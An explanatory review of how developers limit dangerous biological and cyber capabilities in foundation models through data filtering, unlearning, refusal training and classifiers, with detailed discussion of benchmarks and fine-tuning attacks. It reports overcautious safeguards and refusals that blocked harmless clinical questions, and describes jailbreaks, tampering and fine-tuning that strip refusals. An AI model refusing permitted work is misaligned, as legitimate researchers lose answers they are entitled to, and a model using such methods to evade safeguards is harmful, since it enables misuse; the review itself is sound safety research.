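# Controlling dangerous capabilities in foundation models through training data, model weights and surrounding software

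## Dangerous capabilities and the three layers at which they are controlled

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data so that people can adapt it to many tasks. The most familiar are the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents, while a smaller group works on protein or DNA sequences. Broad training gives a model abilities that its developer did not individually choose, some of which are dangerous. A dangerous capability is one that could seriously help someone cause large-scale harm, such as by making a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. Developers try to keep such help from people who would misuse it, and they can do so by acting on the data the model learns from, the model's internals, or the software through which people reach it.

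### What models could do by late 2026

Anthropic judged in its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. OpenAI rates its two GPT-6.2 models High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

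The biological evidence is less settled than those ratings suggest. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed transcripts from a 2025 laboratory study and found that the models of that time often gave novices wrong advice. Models from 2026 are more accurate.

The change is clearer in cybersecurity. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its Critical rating, the first time it had given a model that rating. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in expert-led testing, the model had found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating-system kernel and built working exploits for them. In a government test that followed in December, described in the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models broke into a simulated company network with no deliberately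 planted way in. They succeeded in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. The fastest GPT-6.2 run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). However, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result measures the capabilities those safeguards have to block.

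### From training data to a finished product

Pretraining comes first. The developer feeds the model an enormous body of text, and the model learns to predict each next token, often a word or part of one. An algorithm improves the predictions by adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Nobody picks which facts to keep, so if a virology paper helps with the predictions, some of its content ends up in the weights along with ordinary material such as recipes.

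Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. The developer trains the same weights on a much smaller set of example answers and on ratings of the model's own answers. This stage includes refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, and both developers and customers do it. Fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. For example, a block of weights might be a matrix *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. The adapter replaces *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, so training sets only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 per cent as many. This makes fine-tuning easier both for a hospital that wants a model to follow its style of notes and for someone who wants to train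 a model to stop refusing requests.

At deployment, the developer puts the model behind an app or an API (an interface through which other programs send it requests) and surrounds it with software, including standing instructions, filters, tools and rules on who may use what. As the model processes each request, it computes intermediate numbers called activations, which the developer can read or alter while the model runs. A model's abilities can still grow after deployment. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list extra computing time per question, better tools and access to restricted data among the changes that can make a model more capable than it was when its developer tested it.

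*Position*, a February 2026 paper by Siddiqui, Triantafillou, Krueger and Weller, assigns controls to three layers: training data, model weights and surrounding software. Data-based control changes what the model learns from. A developer can filter harmful documents out of a large collection, build a collection only from chosen material, or generate synthetic text. To keep a capability out, the developer must find nearly every document that contributes to it, but tracing an ability back to particular documents is still an open research problem. If the capability turns up after training, the remedy is to train again on a corrected corpus, which is very expensive.

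Learning-based control changes a model's weights or activations. It includes refusal training, training on human preferences, unlearning (changing a trained model's weights so that it loses chosen knowledge), adversarial training (training the model against simulated attacks) and steering activations while the model runs. Unlike filtering, these methods can often work from an incomplete set of examples, but further training can undo what they train into the weights.

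System-based control uses the software around the model. A separate model called a classifier can label requests and answers as harmful or harmless, and a monitor can read the reasoning that the main model writes before it answers. Most of these checks are probabilistic, and some slow the system down, but a few can give firm guarantees. For example, if an agent has access to a bank account, ordinary code can block a transfer whatever the model outputs.

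Siddiqui and colleagues want developers to use all three layers together, and the industry already describes its practice in similar terms. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, sets out complementary layers under somewhat different headings, with access control as a separate category. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's approach, also covers protecting the weights from theft, which the three-layer scheme leaves out. Developers can do this, for instance, by limiting how many employees can access the weights alone.

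A recent test suggests why a developer would want the layers to overlap. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity group SecureBio tested variants of one model with different safeguards switched on. An early variant without the outer biological classifiers rarely refused requests for help in evading screening, while every variant with the full production safeguards refused them. The surrounding software compensated for a gap in the model's own training, which a tester who saw only the finished product would have missed. After SecureBio reported the gap, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on that task even with the classifiers off.

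### Suppression and removal

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while vetted organisations can apply for Mythos. Any virology capability in Mythos is therefore also present in the model behind Fable, where the safeguards suppress it rather than remove it. A removed capability would be absent from the model and would have to be taught again, so Anthropic could not offer it to a vaccine laboratory by relaxing a safeguard.

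System-based controls are designed to suppress capabilities rather than remove them. Steering also only suppresses them, since it leaves the weights unchanged. Refusal and preference training change the weights, but Siddiqui and colleagues report that they too mostly suppress capabilities. Data filtering and some forms of unlearning are intended to remove them. Whether unlearning does so is in doubt, because several research groups have found traces of supposedly lost knowledge that later re-emerged. Removal is also hard to verify. A model that fails a test of hazardous knowledge may lack the knowledge or may have it in a form that the test did not draw out, and current benchmarks often cannot distinguish between the two.

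(The vocabulary varies. Shah and colleagues put unlearning under the heading "capability suppression", although they mean taking the capability out entirely. In 2025 they called that ideal but technically elusive.)

### Who is on the other side

How much the difference matters depends on what an adversary can touch.

A person who can only send prompts faces all three layers and can change none of them. They have to rely on a jailbreak, an input that persuades or tricks the model into answering a request it was supposed to refuse. A jailbreak has to get past both the refusal training and any classifiers the company runs. Gaps in the model's knowledge are a smaller obstacle than they seem, because the prompt can supply missing information. The Frontier Model Forum warns that pasting dual-use material into the prompt can get around both data filtering and unlearning.

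A customer who fine-tunes a model through a company's service can go further and change its weights. The customer supplies training examples, and the company runs the training and hosts the result. This training can weaken refusals and unlearning, sometimes unintentionally, and can teach the model what the developer had filtered out of its original data. But the company still controls the surrounding software, so it can inspect the training examples beforehand and keep running its classifiers on the model's answers afterwards.

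A developer cannot stop someone who holds a model's weights from running it on private hardware without filters, altering its activations, or training it for as long as their money lasts. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, whose weights are free to download, run and modify. A closed model's weights stay on the developer's servers, so an outsider can get them only if they are stolen or leaked. The original training data is the one thing a weight holder cannot change, which is why Siddiqui and colleagues consider control of the data the most robust defence for open-weight releases. The defence is still limited because the weight holder can train the model on new data.

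Open-weight models are also close behind closed ones. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two recent open models, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Goemans and colleagues point out that more computing time per question can narrow the gap, because within limits it lets a weaker model match a stronger one. If the gap stays where it is, abilities that companies put behind classifiers at the end of 2026 will be available without them around the middle of 2027, so the software around a closed model will have delayed unrestricted access by only a matter of months.

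### Dual use

This knowledge is dual-use, which complicates removing all of it. Virology is used to develop vaccines as well as weapons, and a defender has to find a software flaw before repairing it, just as an attacker has to find it before exploiting it. The Frontier Model Forum judges that removing all such knowledge would severely degrade a model for legitimate science, medicine and security work. The same problem affects specialised biological models. Some of their developers publish only part of their methods, partly to limit misuse, and AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) tests whether coding agents can fill in the rest.

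Suppression also hinders legitimate users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced the first Fable model in June, with safeguards that sent queries on some topics to a weaker model. The company had tuned the safeguards to err on the side of caution, and they triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, sometimes on harmless requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the biology blocks by about 85 per cent while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

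*Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher's blog post on bede.im, describes asking several models how a laboratory technique selectively breaks open mammalian cells in clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the older Opus 5 and all four open-weight models answered. The test used one prompt, graded by a single expert, so it is weak evidence of how often such refusals happen. It does show that a badly placed line can deny a clinical researcher an answer that an attacker could still get by downloading an open-weight model.

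### Are hard limits a separate goal from alignment?

Siddiqui and colleagues argue that limiting dangerous capabilities should be a goal in its own right. Most developers treat it as part of alignment, which means getting a model to follow human intentions and values. Alignment depends on context, they argue, because an answer that suits a classroom may be unethical or illegal elsewhere. Attackers exploit this by presenting a harmful request as an educational one. Siddiqui and colleagues would therefore prohibit a few capabilities no matter who asks or why, such as giving detailed operational guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal. If the limit is a separate goal, developers have no reason to confine it to post-training and can also enforce it in the training data and surrounding software.

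Siddiqui and colleagues argue that even a fully aligned model needs hard limits on its capabilities in case it misjudges a request, because attackers exploit a model's reliance on context. The opposing view is that such a model would understand what people want, including that they do not want a pandemic, and would withhold dangerous help without these limits. Post-training for safety also tends to make models somewhat worse at other tasks. Siddiqui and colleagues conjecture that the limits on capability cause most of this loss and that alignment itself causes little. If so, spreading the limits over three layers should do less damage than putting them all in the weights.

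The argument that guardrails make models less useful is the weaker of the two. Its main support is that models over-refuse, which shows that guardrails reduce usefulness but not what share of the loss they cause. The argument from context works against existing models, which people do fool. It is less effective against the ideal model in the opposing view, which is assumed to judge context well. Fine-tuning seems the better reply there, because anyone who holds the weights can retrain even a perfectly aligned model to remove its alignment, without fooling it first.

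"Regardless of context" is also stricter than what companies practise. Anthropic takes context into account when it gives a vetted laboratory access to Mythos, but it establishes that context through an application process, where a false story is harder to sustain than in a chat. Siddiqui and colleagues concede that dual use makes absolute limits hard to define. Their case is strongest for a short list of requests with hardly any legitimate use, and it weakens quickly as the list expands towards ordinary virology.

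They also consider a more pessimistic objection, that knowledge in a large model is so diffuse and interconnected that nobody can remove the hazardous part without harming general reasoning. Even if the removal succeeded, the model might infer the missing knowledge from the harmless facts that remain. They reply that a control does not have to be perfect. One that fails against an adversary with the weights, the training data and unlimited resources may still stop most real adversaries, who have limited money and skill, if it makes the capability hard enough to recover.

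## Defining the capability and the test before building a control

Whether a control makes a capability "hard enough to recover" depends on what counts as the capability, who is trying to recover it and how much they can spend. A developer who decides these points after building the control can easily choose answers that make it look effective. It's safer to decide beforehand which capability to control, what to measure as a proxy for it, what the model should lose and keep, which adversary to plan for, and what result would count as failure.

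### Which capability

"Biological weapons" is too broad a category to test. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a second draft of voluntary guidelines from the US standards agency, starts from threat profiles. Each profile names an actor, the chain of tasks the actor must complete, which of those tasks a model could help with, and the resulting harm. One capability may need several profiles because, for example, a criminal group and a state would use automated discovery of software flaws differently.

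A model may help with only a few steps in the chain. Someone who wants to release a pathogen needs materials, equipment and manual skill as well as knowledge. NIST counts only the marginal risk, meaning what the model adds to the tools the actor already has. A developer who removes textbook facts may therefore lower a model's test score without making an attack harder.

### Which proxy

The most direct test would be to ask the model for real weapon instructions and check whether they work. Running that test is dangerous, and publishing the questions with their correct answers would help attackers. Researchers therefore test a safer body of knowledge or a safer task as a proxy, expecting the model's performance on it to rise and fall with the dangerous capability. When testers attack a model's safeguards, NIST wants any proxy task to be at least as easy as the harmful one, so that failure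 on the proxy is evidence that the harmful task would fail too.

The standard proxy for hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000 (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024, *The WMDP Benchmark*). The total is 4,157 questions in one version of the paper and 3,668 in the public release.

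The test questions are based on a threat model for each field. In biology, the model runs from the idea for an attack through repeated designing, building and testing. In cybersecurity, it runs from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a machine after breaking in. The cyber questions focus on finding flaws and writing exploits, often the hardest stage and one where AI could help a great deal.

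The writers then looked for questions one step away from the hazard. Some cover a precursor, such as research on enhancing known pathogens, which comes before developing new ones. Others cover a neighbouring topic close to what is sensitive, or one component of a weapon that needs several. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Two further experts screened each biology and chemistry question for sensitive information, and lawyers reviewed the set against US export rules.

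Li and colleagues also used the questions removed in this screening to check the proxy. They tested two models on 122 biology questions withheld as too sensitive to publish, and both scored about as well on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning. This is good evidence that WMDP scores track more hazardous knowledge of the same kind. It's weaker evidence about anything else, because the private questions share a writing process and format with the public ones.

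### What a WMDP score misses

A model can answer many WMDP questions without knowing the subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance*, a study of filtering training data, that always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the biology questions, against 25 per cent for random guessing. They also found that three language models scored between 50 and 55 per cent when given only the answer options. The best of them, Llama 3.3, had a reported training cutoff before WMDP was released, so it had probably not memorised the answers.

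All three models guessed correctly on 405 of the 1,273 biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues dropped these and kept the other 868 as a harder subset, WMDP-Bio Robust. They also made a 1,076-question "cloze" version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The tester computes how probable the model finds each answer as a continuation of the question, corrects for the answer's length, and takes the most probable one as the model's choice. Scores fell on both:

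| Model | All biology questions | Robust subset | Cloze subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 64.6% | 46.3% |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.6% | 61.4% | 49.8% |
| Gemma-3 4B Instruct | 63.9% | 53.7% | 38.1% |

Llama beats Tulu on multiple choice and loses to it on the cloze version, so even the ranking of models depends on the format.

The Robust subset still contains questions that two of the three models guessed. It may also have lost some good questions, since a model with knowledge of virology can sometimes pick out the one true statement among four without seeing the question.

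A low score can also mislead if the model has had little training on multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues tested for this by training a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points on the Robust subset, so lack of training on the format did not explain the gap between their scores.

Neither repair turns a test of knowledge into a test of skill. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the steps an attack requires. Real biological work may also involve interpreting images and using tools, and a novice has to carry out the advice by hand. The 2025 laboratory study that Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed comes much closer to testing skill, because it put novices at a bench with a model to advise them. Skill is easier to test in cybersecurity because the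 work happens on a computer, so the AI Security Institute could test models directly on a simulated network.

Laboratory trials are slow and expensive, so NIST suggests starting with cheap automated tests and moving to costlier ones if the results are worrying or unclear. This approach is reasonable for showing that a model lacks a capability before any control is applied. It is riskier afterwards, because the control may have lowered the model's score on the automated tests without reducing the capability itself.

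### What to forget and what to keep

The forget set is the data or tasks on which the model should get worse, and the retain set is the data or tasks on which it should perform as well as before. For biology, Li and colleagues built the forget set from the published papers that the question writers had used. For cybersecurity, they collected relevant passages from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They wanted a method that removes a whole field of knowledge using a limited sample of it, so they did not train on the questions themselves.

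Their retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They had also assembled harmless biology and computing texts, but training on material similar to the forget set tended to restore the lost knowledge, so their method worked better with a very different retain set. With Wikitext as the retain set, the smaller of their two models fell only from 58.5 to 57.0 per cent on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, and its college biology score held up. But it lost much of its introductory virology and computer security, which a medical student or a network administrator would notice. Such losses barely change an average over dozens of subjects, so the subjects nearest the forget set need separate scores.

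Li and colleagues did not attempt unlearning for chemistry because they doubted that the safety benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

### Measuring what is gone

The simplest measure is accuracy above chance. On four-option questions, where chance is 25 per cent, a hypothetical model scores 70 per cent before the control, 30 per cent after it, and 60 per cent after an attacker fine-tunes it.

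- Performance above chance before the control: 70 − 25 = 45 points.
- Removed by the control: 70 − 30 = 40 points, and 40/45 = 89 per cent of above-chance performance.
- Restored by fine-tuning: 60 − 30 = 30 points, and 30/40 = 75 per cent of what the control removed.

Subtracting chance matters because a model that guesses every answer at random still gets a quarter of them right. Without the subtraction, the control would seem to have removed only 40/70, or 57 per cent, of the capability. Suppose the model can answer a share *k* of the questions without guessing and guesses the rest at random. Its accuracy is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, and the three scores correspond to *k* values of 60, 7 and 47 per cent.

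The number of questions affects how clearly a score can be distinguished from chance. On the 868 Robust questions, the standard error of a guessing model's score is about 1.5 points, so 30 per cent is clearly above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. On 100 questions, the standard error is 4.3 points, and 30 per cent could easily be luck. A score far below 25 per cent is also a bad sign, because a model that reliably avoids the right answers must have some way of distinguishing them from the wrong ones.

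Testers can measure a model's loss on held-out text without writing any questions. They take hazardous-domain documents that the model has not trained on and average −log *p* over the tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the loss falls from 2.3 to 2.0 (using natural logarithms), the typical probability of the correct token has risen from about 10 to 13.5 per cent. When a model gradually relearns hazardous material, its loss can fall before its accuracy on questions changes. However, much of any scientific paper is ordinary scientific prose, so fine-tuning can lower the loss by teaching style alone. A sensible reference point is the loss of a similar model that never trained on the hazardous material.

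Refusals need a different measure, since a model may know an answer and decline to give it. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses a harmfulness score from 0 to 1 that rises as the model's answer to a harmful request becomes more compliant, specific and convincing. A fluent but wrong answer can get a high score. For some of their own tests, O'Brien and colleagues changed the grader's instructions so that it also rated correctness.

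### The adversary's budget and the recovery cost

All these measures describe a model at one moment. Recovery cost measures the data, training steps, computing or money an adversary would need to restore the capability to a stated level. It also gives a practical way to tell suppression from removal. The control has plausibly removed the capability if restoring it takes about the same resources as teaching it to a comparable model that never had it, but if restoring it takes only a hundredth as much, most of the capability was still there.

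Researchers have assumed very different adversaries. O'Brien and colleagues compared their own fine-tuning attacks with those in ten earlier studies of dual-use biology. The longest attack in each earlier study ran for between 8 and 3,000 steps, and four of the ten studies stopped at 20 or fewer. O'Brien and colleagues ran theirs for 10,000 steps.

Steps alone are a poor measure of fine-tuning, though, because the number of training examples per step varies. The study with 3,000 steps used one example per step, while another stopped at 500 steps but used up to 128 examples in each, so the shorter run could have processed about 21 times as many examples. The same problem affects a comparison by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, an August review of the field. They write that defenders often report resistance to thousands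 or tens of thousands of fine-tuning *examples*, while the best defences last only several hundred *steps* when other researchers attack them. At 64 examples per step, 300 steps would use 19,200 examples, so the difference may be smaller than it appears.

The attacks in *Deep Ignorance* needed little computing. They used about 305 million tokens and took 17 hours on two high-end chips, or 34 chip-hours, which would cost about $100 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. Training the original model took more than 15,000 chip-hours.

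Data may be the bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues cite the $200,000 cost of WMDP in suggesting that a good fine-tuning set could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars, or more if the material were truly hazardous. But the $200,000 also covered writing and checking exam questions, which an attacker doesn't need. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much the difficulty of getting data would hinder attackers. Until someone measures this, reports of recovery cost should list the attacker's spending on data and computing separately.

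Testers are often weaker than the adversaries they stand in for. NIST advises comparing the testers' expertise, time and resources with those of the real adversary. Where the testers fall short, it advises making their task easier, for example by giving them more access to the model.

### What counts as failure

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the first draft of the same guidelines, recommended that developers set a threshold of unacceptable risk for each threat profile. The second draft instead recommends that they match safeguards to the capabilities they expect, which leaves more room for argument after the results are known.

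A threshold for the hypothetical model might be that the control fails if an adversary with $10,000 can restore more than half of the capability it removed, while the model's general score drops by no more than a tenth. Fine-tuning restored 75 per cent, so the control failed if the attack stayed within the limits on budget and general score. Choosing one half is still a judgement. NIST warned in the first draft that the link between a measured capability and real harm is often unclear, and nobody knows at what WMDP score a model becomes useful to a terrorist.

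### How a test can mislead

Testing a defence against a weak attacker is the easiest way to get a good result. One defence that Hossain and colleagues tested held the harmfulness score to 0.07 against an attack limited to 64 steps, but the score reached at least 0.82 under the full-strength attack. Fine-tuning is only one form of tampering. Casper and colleagues list others, including deleting some of the weights, storing them at lower precision and merging two models. They report that nobody has yet properly tested tamper-resistant training against these other forms.

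Even a strong attack can fail because of a badly chosen learning rate (the size of each change to the weights), and a real attacker would try another. Hossain and colleagues therefore ran 40 trials with different training settings for each pairing of a model with an attack. A single failed attack is very weak evidence that a defense works, particularly if the defender tried dozens of settings before choosing the best.

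Searching for the most harmful result can favour broken models. When Hossain and colleagues maximised harmfulness with no other condition, one model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 59 to 18 per cent. It complied with harmful requests but had probably become too incapable to help much. The researchers therefore counted only attacks that lowered a model's general score by no more than 10 per cent. Controls need the same check, because a model that can no longer answer anything will also score 25 per cent on WMDP.

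The hardest fault to avoid is tuning a control on the benchmark later used to evaluate it. Li and colleagues kept the WMDP questions out of training, but their biology forget set consists of the papers from which those questions were written. O'Brien and colleagues used the same collection both to build their filter and to attack the filtered model. This makes the attack demanding, because it trains the model on the literature the test covers. But a control built this way could miss hazardous knowledge that the question writers never sampled, and the test would not detect the gap.

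*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), a November paper on unlearning, still uses WMDP's documents as the forget set and Wikitext as the retain set, and one of its two models is Zephyr-7B, which Li and colleagues used in 2024. Reusing the same data and model makes results easy to compare across the years, but it also gives researchers years to fit their methods to one test. NIST recommends keeping training and test data apart and measuring any overlap. A stricter remedy would be a second set of questions, written by different experts from different sources, that the developer opens only once the control is final.

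### What developers publish

Few developers of open-weight models report any test of this kind. For their August review, Casper and colleagues read the documentation of the most popular model that each of ten organisations with heavily downloaded models had released between January and October 2025. Only OpenAI had published a tampering test, in a separate paper on worst-case fine-tuning of its gpt-oss model. None of the ten developers mentioned training for tamper resistance. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, some in no more than a sentence or two. Casper and colleagues also found no tampering tests for several popular image and video generators.

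Casper and colleagues recorded what developers disclosed without judging its quality, and they caution that a developer may have run tests without reporting them. The sample also predates the open models of 2026. Still, the lack of reported tests matters more for open weights than for a model behind an API, because a developer cannot recall copies already downloaded. If the developers of the other nine never ran such a test, outside researchers or attackers will be the first to measure how hard the capability is to recover, and only after release.

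## Filtering dangerous material out of the training data

The surest way to make a capability hard to recover would be never to teach it to the model. Data filtering attempts this by removing documents, or parts of documents, from the corpus before training. Researchers first used it against offensive language. In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) used a language model to find and remove undesirable web text. Models trained on the remaining text produced less toxic outputs in the worst cases.

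To filter out weapons knowledge, the developer defines the dangerous material, and experts or a strong model label a sample of documents by that definition. A classifier trained on the sample then scores every document in the corpus. The developer chooses a threshold, discards the documents that score above it, and trains a model from scratch on the rest, usually with other text added to keep the total amount the same.

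The last step is to compare the model with an otherwise identical one trained on the unfiltered corpus. Training the second model is expensive, but without it nobody can separate the effect of the filter from weaknesses the model would have had anyway. The makers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals and plants, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody knows how well the model would have performed with them.

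### Precision and recall

Recall (*R*) is the share of dangerous documents that the filter removes, and precision (*P*) is the share of removed documents that were dangerous. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Researchers often combine the two in the F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which gives them equal weight.

Equal weight works poorly here because dangerous documents are rare. In a corpus of a million documents, 1,000 of them dangerous, a filter that removes 98 per cent of the dangerous documents and 1 per cent of the rest would discard 980 dangerous documents and 9,990 others.

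- Dangerous documents removed: 980, so recall is 98 per cent and 20 get through.
- Harmless documents removed: 1 per cent of 999,000, or 9,990.
- Precision: 980/(980 + 9,990), or about 9 per cent.

The filter's precision is only 9 per cent, but the developer loses just a hundredth of the harmless text and can replace it. The 20 missed documents may matter more, since a large model can learn a fact from a few examples. That is a reason to set the threshold low. However, the harmless documents removed are close in subject to the dangerous ones, so most of the loss is research on vaccines and infectious disease.

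### *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred on the side of removing too much. Their filter has two stages, so that the compute-intensive classifier runs on only a small part of the corpus.

The first stage is a keyword list. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted technical terms from 15,231 of the papers in WMDP's biology forget set, and a second pass kept the 6,178 terms relevant to biological risk. Documents containing at least two of these terms, about 8 per cent of the main corpus, went on to the second stage. On a labelled test set that included web pages, the list had a recall of 98 per cent and a precision of 44 per cent.

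In the second stage, a classifier built on ModernBERT, a small text-reading model, scored the documents that the list had flagged. Its training examples were mostly scientific papers, but dangerous knowledge can also appear in other forms, so the researchers used a language model to rewrite papers as lectures, articles and exams. They removed a document if the classifier gave any passage in it about a 1 per cent or higher chance of being dangerous (the exact threshold was 0.0105).

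The whole pipeline used 0.83 per cent as much compute as training the model. About 70 per cent of that went on preparing the classifier and its examples, an amount that need not grow with the corpus.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) on 550 billion tokens each. In the final stage, the last 50 billion tokens, the mixture contained more scientific text. For some models, they filtered the data with only the keyword list, so they discarded every document it caught. For others, they used the classifier in the final stage or throughout. The general average below covers MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

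| Filter | Biology, Robust subset | Biology, cloze | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Keyword list throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Keyword list, with classifier in final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Keyword list and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

On the cloze questions, filtering lowered the score to about the 25 per cent expected from guessing. On multiple choice, it removed only 42 to 50 per cent of the above-chance score, though some of the remaining score probably reflects skill at guessing from the options. The unfiltered model wasn't strong. It scored only 11 points above chance on the cloze questions, so there was little for filtering to remove, and the researchers had stopped at models that passed 50 per cent on the full WMDP biology set.

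The general scores hardly changed. One filtered model beat the unfiltered one by almost two points, but nearly all of that gain came from a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Removing virology is unlikely to help with that, so the gain probably reflects variation between training runs. The averages also don't show the effect on the subjects most at risk. O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of their separate check on ordinary biology because those subjects overlap too much with WMDP, so the check can't show how much less useful a filtered model would be to a virology student.

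The researchers' main result is that the filtered models substantially resisted fine-tuning throughout the attack described earlier, which ran for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the relevant papers. They estimate that filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best safeguards added after pretraining. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its own activations when it processes harmful text.

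The researchers also fine-tuned the same models on Wikipedia articles, which have little to do with biological weapons. This gentler test better distinguishes suppressed knowledge from removed knowledge, because anything that comes back after training on unrelated text must have been in the weights all along. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' biology scores did not change, so there is no sign that the filtered models held suppressed knowledge.

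Filtering did less well against an attack that optimised changes to the activations directly. The attack raised multiple-choice scores surprisingly far but failed on the cloze questions, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it taught the models tricks for the test format. Filtering also does not stop a model from using a dangerous document supplied at run time, which is one reason they also tried combining it with circuit breaking.

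They concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Anyone equipped to run a hundred steps could run several thousand more at little extra cost. Getting enough hazardous text to train on may be harder.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models falsehoods in place of the missing facts. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers with wrong information and mixed the results into the final stage of training. This slightly slowed relearning on the multiple-choice test, but it often raised the models' scores on other measures of hazardous biology, perhaps because even false papers familiarised them with the vocabulary.

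### Anthropic's filter

Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month, August 2025. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025) compared six ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The method that needed the least compute matched text against a list of suspicious names. Another flagged a document if a language model specialised in weapons material predicted its text much better than an ordinary model did.

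They had no labelled documents to test these classifiers on, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. Its answers to WMDP questions served as harmful documents, and its answers to ordinary science questions served as harmless ones. Sonnet was also the best classifier when prompted with a description of what to flag, with an F1 score of 0.96. They did the filtering with a much smaller fine-tuned model, which scored 0.94, because running Sonnet over a whole pretraining corpus would have cost too much.

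At the highlighted filtering threshold, the model trained on filtered data scored 30.8 per cent on WMDP, compared with 33.7 per cent for an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. Random guessing would score 25 per cent.

- Above chance without the filter: 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points.
- Above chance with the filter: 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points.
- Reduction: 8.7 − 5.8 = 2.9 points, and 2.9/8.7 = 33 per cent.

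The "33 per cent" reduction that Chen and colleagues report is a drop of 2.9 points on the test. Each score has an uncertainty of 0.4 points. If those are standard errors, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 22 to 44 per cent. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in ordinary chemistry and biology, prose or code, though the results for mathematics were noisier.

The experiment by Chen and colleagues is decent evidence that a filter can separate weapons material from ordinary science in a company's own training corpus, but poor evidence about capable models, because even the matching model trained on unfiltered data barely beat guessing. They left fine-tuning to future work, so we don't know how much of it would restore the filtered knowledge.

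### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Both of these filters keep or discard whole documents, even a travel guide with only one paragraph on treating malaria. But a model can learn from fragments, as GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, did when it picked up some French from phrases scattered through English web pages.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They tried to remove a model's capability in medicine while keeping its capability in biology, a neighbouring field. They chose medicine rather than weapons because they could not afford to train large models, and small ones know too little about weapons for anyone to measure the loss. Medicine is common enough on the web for a small model to learn, and good exams for it already exist. Even so, a model with 1.8 billion parameters did poorly in medicine after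 training on ordinary web pages, so they had to train on a collection of educational ones.

Medicine is an imperfect stand-in for weapons knowledge, because medical material is spread over much of the web, while weapons knowledge is rarer and more specialised. A filter for weapons material would have less to find, but each document it missed might matter more.

In the corpus studied, about 77 per cent of documents contained at least one medical token. A document classifier labelled 18 per cent of documents medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical. Discarding those documents would therefore remove a lot of harmless text and still leave medical passages in the rest of the corpus.

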